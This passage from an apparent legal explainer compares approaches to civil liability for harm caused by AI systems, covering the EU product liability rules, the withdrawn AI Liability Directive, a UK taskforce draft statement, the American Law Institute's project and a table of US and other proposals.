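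The directive's preamble distinguishes software from information, which is not a product, so it is uncertain how the directive applies to a chatbot's words. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper column recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held, under the previous directive, that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that a wrong dose from its chatbot is like the column's mistake. The stronger argument is that the wrong dose may show that the chatbot's software is defective, because the software generated the advice, whereas the newspaper only carried it.

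The directive does not cover free and open-source software unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model's weights would be exempt, but a company that builds the model into a commercial product would be responsible for its defects. The injured person's rights therefore depend on how the supplier distributed the software, not on who she is.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The presumption was weaker against people who used AI privately, but the proposal did not distinguish between claimants. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect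 of agreement, and it did so that October.

### The English draft statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, consulted on a draft statement about harm from AI until 13 February 2026. As the law firm HSF Kramer notes in its summary, the draft explains existing law and does not propose reforms.

The taskforce thinks a duty of care for physical injury could extend to various companies in the supply chain, depending on the facts and who had control. It thinks a supplier is very unlikely to be liable for someone else's deliberate misuse, and that merely knowing a general-purpose system could be misused would not be enough. A supplier might be liable if it had created a source of danger, for instance by building a model it knew could cause certain harms and leaving out suitable safeguards. This is close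 to Lord Goff's example of fireworks in an unlocked shed.

The claimant's relationship with the company still matters for financial loss, because the company is liable only if it assumed responsibility to her. A developer that doesn't know how people will use its general chatbot's answers is much less likely to be liable for such loss than one that built a tool for a known purpose.

The taskforce also thinks that England's strict product liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, probably does not cover AI software that isn't part of a physical product. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act and planned to consult on reforms in the second half of 2026. For now, someone injured by a chatbot in London may have to prove negligence, while someone injured in Paris would not.

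### The American Law Institute's project

American courts may eventually receive guidance from the American Law Institute, which wrote the Restatements. Its Council approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names Mark Geistfeld and Ketan Ramakrishnan as the project's two reporters, the scholars who lead the drafting. They are writing "Principles" rather than a Restatement because there are not yet enough court decisions to restate.

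The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it will not settle claims like Craddock's over faulty legal documents. Geistfeld has identified the division of responsibility along the supply chain as one of the hard questions. Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) reports that in a May 2026 interview he discussed how liability might be divided among developers, deployers, companies that integrate models into other products, and end users, but the law firm's account includes no answer.

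The project was still in development then, and the American Law Institute shares its drafts only with members and participants, who include lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The reporters' articles are an unreliable guide to the final text, because the institute's Council and members can require changes. It isn't publicly known whether the Principles will distinguish users from bystanders.

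### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Protected persons | Standard of liability | Graded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island S0358 (2025) | Non-users | Strict for the developer, if the model's conduct would be wrongful in a human | Yes, non-users first |
| Rhode Island H8052 (2026) | Anyone injured | Similar, but with defences that also defeat other claims | No |
| AI LEAD Act | Individuals; unclear for businesses | Negligence, broken promises, and strict liability for dangerous defects | Only slightly, in favour of minors |
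| Hawley–Murphy bill | Victims of hacking by AI agents | Failure to put reasonable limits on hacking skills | No |
| CLAIM Act draft | Third parties harmed by AI agents | Liability despite reasonable care | Yes, if limited to third parties |
| California AB 316 | Any claimant | Existing law, without the defence that the AI acted autonomously | No |
| Chatbot duty of care | Minors | Reasonable care, with testing and public reports | Yes, by age |
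| Negligence shield for end users | Careless users, as defendants | Users liable only for intention or recklessness | No, but bystanders may lose a claim |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Any natural person | Strict liability for defective products | No |
| EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn) | Anyone with a fault-based claim | Fault, with easier proof | No |
| UK draft statement | Anyone owed a duty under existing law | Mainly negligence | Only for financial loss, by relationship |
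| American Law Institute's Principles | People who suffer physical harm | Not yet public | Not yet public |
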